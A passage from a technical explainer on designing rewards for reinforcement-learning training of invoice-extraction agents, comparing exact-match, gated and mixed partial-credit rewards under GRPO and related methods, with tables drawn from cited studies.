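Results on real mathematics problems are less clear. Progressive Point Matching solved 25.8% of its training problems on the first try, compared with 20.3% for ordinary GRPO, but it scored lower than GRPO on the AIME 2025 competition, 53.5% to 56.0%. It did better than GRPO on problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, where a strict reward gives almost no training signal.

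Fu and colleagues also point out that a limit on output length can undermine the guarantee, because the best policy for an agent that can't finish within the limit is to collect as much partial credit as possible. This would apply to an agent without enough room to write out a 392-leaf catalogue.

### Designs for the invoice

A developer who wants partial credit in training and perfect records at the end has several options. Here is what three rewards give for the same records:

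| Record | Exact match | Gate, then field accuracy | 0.3 × field accuracy + 0.7 if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight leaves right | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total wrong | 0 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Six leaves wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Not valid JSON | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward can give credit for field accuracy only after the output passes a gate, and that gate can check more than the format. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward for programming agents that equals the share of requested behaviours that work, provided every existing feature still works. An agent that adds all 12 requested behaviours but breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0.

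On the invoice, the gate could require the supplier, currency and total to be right, which would match the evaluation suggested earlier for an accounts department. If an agent gets each leaf right 70% of the time, independently, about 3% of groups of eight records contain none that passes this gate, while 62% contain none that passes exact match. A graded score like this could serve as both reward and evaluation.

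The Extract-0 team trained a document-extraction model with gated partial credit, but no published experiment appears to compare this design directly with exact match.

A score based on the share of checks passed doesn't account for a record's length. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer's command line, notes that passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task and 2 of 4 on an easy one both give a share of 0.5. It therefore gives a fixed reward for each check passed, so the hard task earns more. It trains with PPO, which doesn't scale rewards within a group. GRPO would cancel most of the difference between the two tasks because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

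Mixing the two rules, with 0.7 of the reward for a perfect record and 0.3 for field accuracy, removes the incentive to ignore the handwritten corrections. An agent earns 0.26 on average if it ignores them and 0.59 if it works through them. With these weights, one more percentage point of perfect records raises the reward as much as 2.3 more points of field accuracy.

Under GRPO, the mixture's effect depends on whether a group contains a perfect record. The four rollouts from the first section include one perfect record, two with a single wrong leaf and one with six. Their mean reward under the mixture is 0.40, so the record with the wrong total falls below the mean, whereas it was above the mean under field accuracy. But if a group contains no perfect record, every reward in it is 0.3 times the field accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.3, so the group has the same effect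 as it would under field accuracy alone, and lowering the 0.3 to 0.1 would make no difference.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested a very similar mixture on AppWorld. They gave a reward of 1 for completing the task plus 0.5 times the share of checks passed, equivalent to weights of two-thirds and one-third. They excluded checks that passed before the agent acted, so an idle agent received no reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

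| Model and test | Completion only | Mixture, one score per attempt | Mixture, progress credited turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, standard | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, harder | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, harder | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

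The mixture did better than the strict reward in four rows and worse in two, always by 2 points or less. Scores varied by 1 to 4 points between runs in most cases, so the mixture shows no clear gain. One reason may be that partial credit doesn't always distinguish one failure from another. For the smallest model, even with turn-by-turn credit, only 55% of the groups without a success showed any difference in progress.

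Crediting progress to the turn where it happened helped in every row, even though each attempt's total score stayed the same. The benefit may not carry over to an agent that submits a whole record in one tool call, because all its progress comes in a single turn. An agent that fills in a form field by field would be more likely to benefit.

The details of turn-by-turn credit can greatly affect a model's score. When Ma and colleagues discounted later rewards by 5% per turn, the largest model's score on the standard test fell from 78.7% to 65.1%. Discounting gives less credit to long attempts, and in the two smaller models it led to shorter attempts and more failures on tasks that needed many steps.

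**Moving from graded to strict.** Training could start with field accuracy and end with exact match, using

reward = (1 − w) × field accuracy + w × exact match

and raising w from 0 to 1. Under GRPO, a gradual change is less gradual than it looks. In a group without a perfect record, the factor 1 − w cancels just as the 0.3 did, so field accuracy keeps its full influence there until w reaches 1, when it suddenly has none. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would let partial credit fade smoothly.

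The evidence for reward schedules is limited. Shang and colleagues cite one study in favour of switching from partial to binary rewards, and Pu and colleagues cite another that recommends staged rewards for small models, but neither study concerns extraction.

**Choosing by the rate of perfect rollouts.** Before training, a developer can run the agent on a sample of tasks and count the perfect records. Pu and colleagues use this rate to set the group size. If a share p of rollouts succeeds and the developer wants a fraction τ of groups to contain a success, the group needs about

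n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

rollouts. For τ = 80% and a ten-field record with independent errors, this gives:

| Accuracy per field | Perfect rollouts | Rollouts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1,650 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 57 |
| 80% | 11% | 15 |
| 90% | 35% | 4 |

At 80% or 90% accuracy per field, a developer can train on exact match from the start. At 50%, exact match won't work without easier tasks or some partial credit. At 70%, the choice depends on how much time and compute a rollout takes, which is little for a one-page invoice and a lot for an agent that needs 50 turns to finish a task.

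Pu and colleagues apply the formula only to group size, so using it to choose between rewards goes beyond what they tested. They also describe the result as a minimum, since it rests on a small sample and treats rollouts as independent. The developer should measure the rate of perfect records separately on the hardest documents, because an average of 11% could come from clean printouts alone, with no perfect records among the poor scans.
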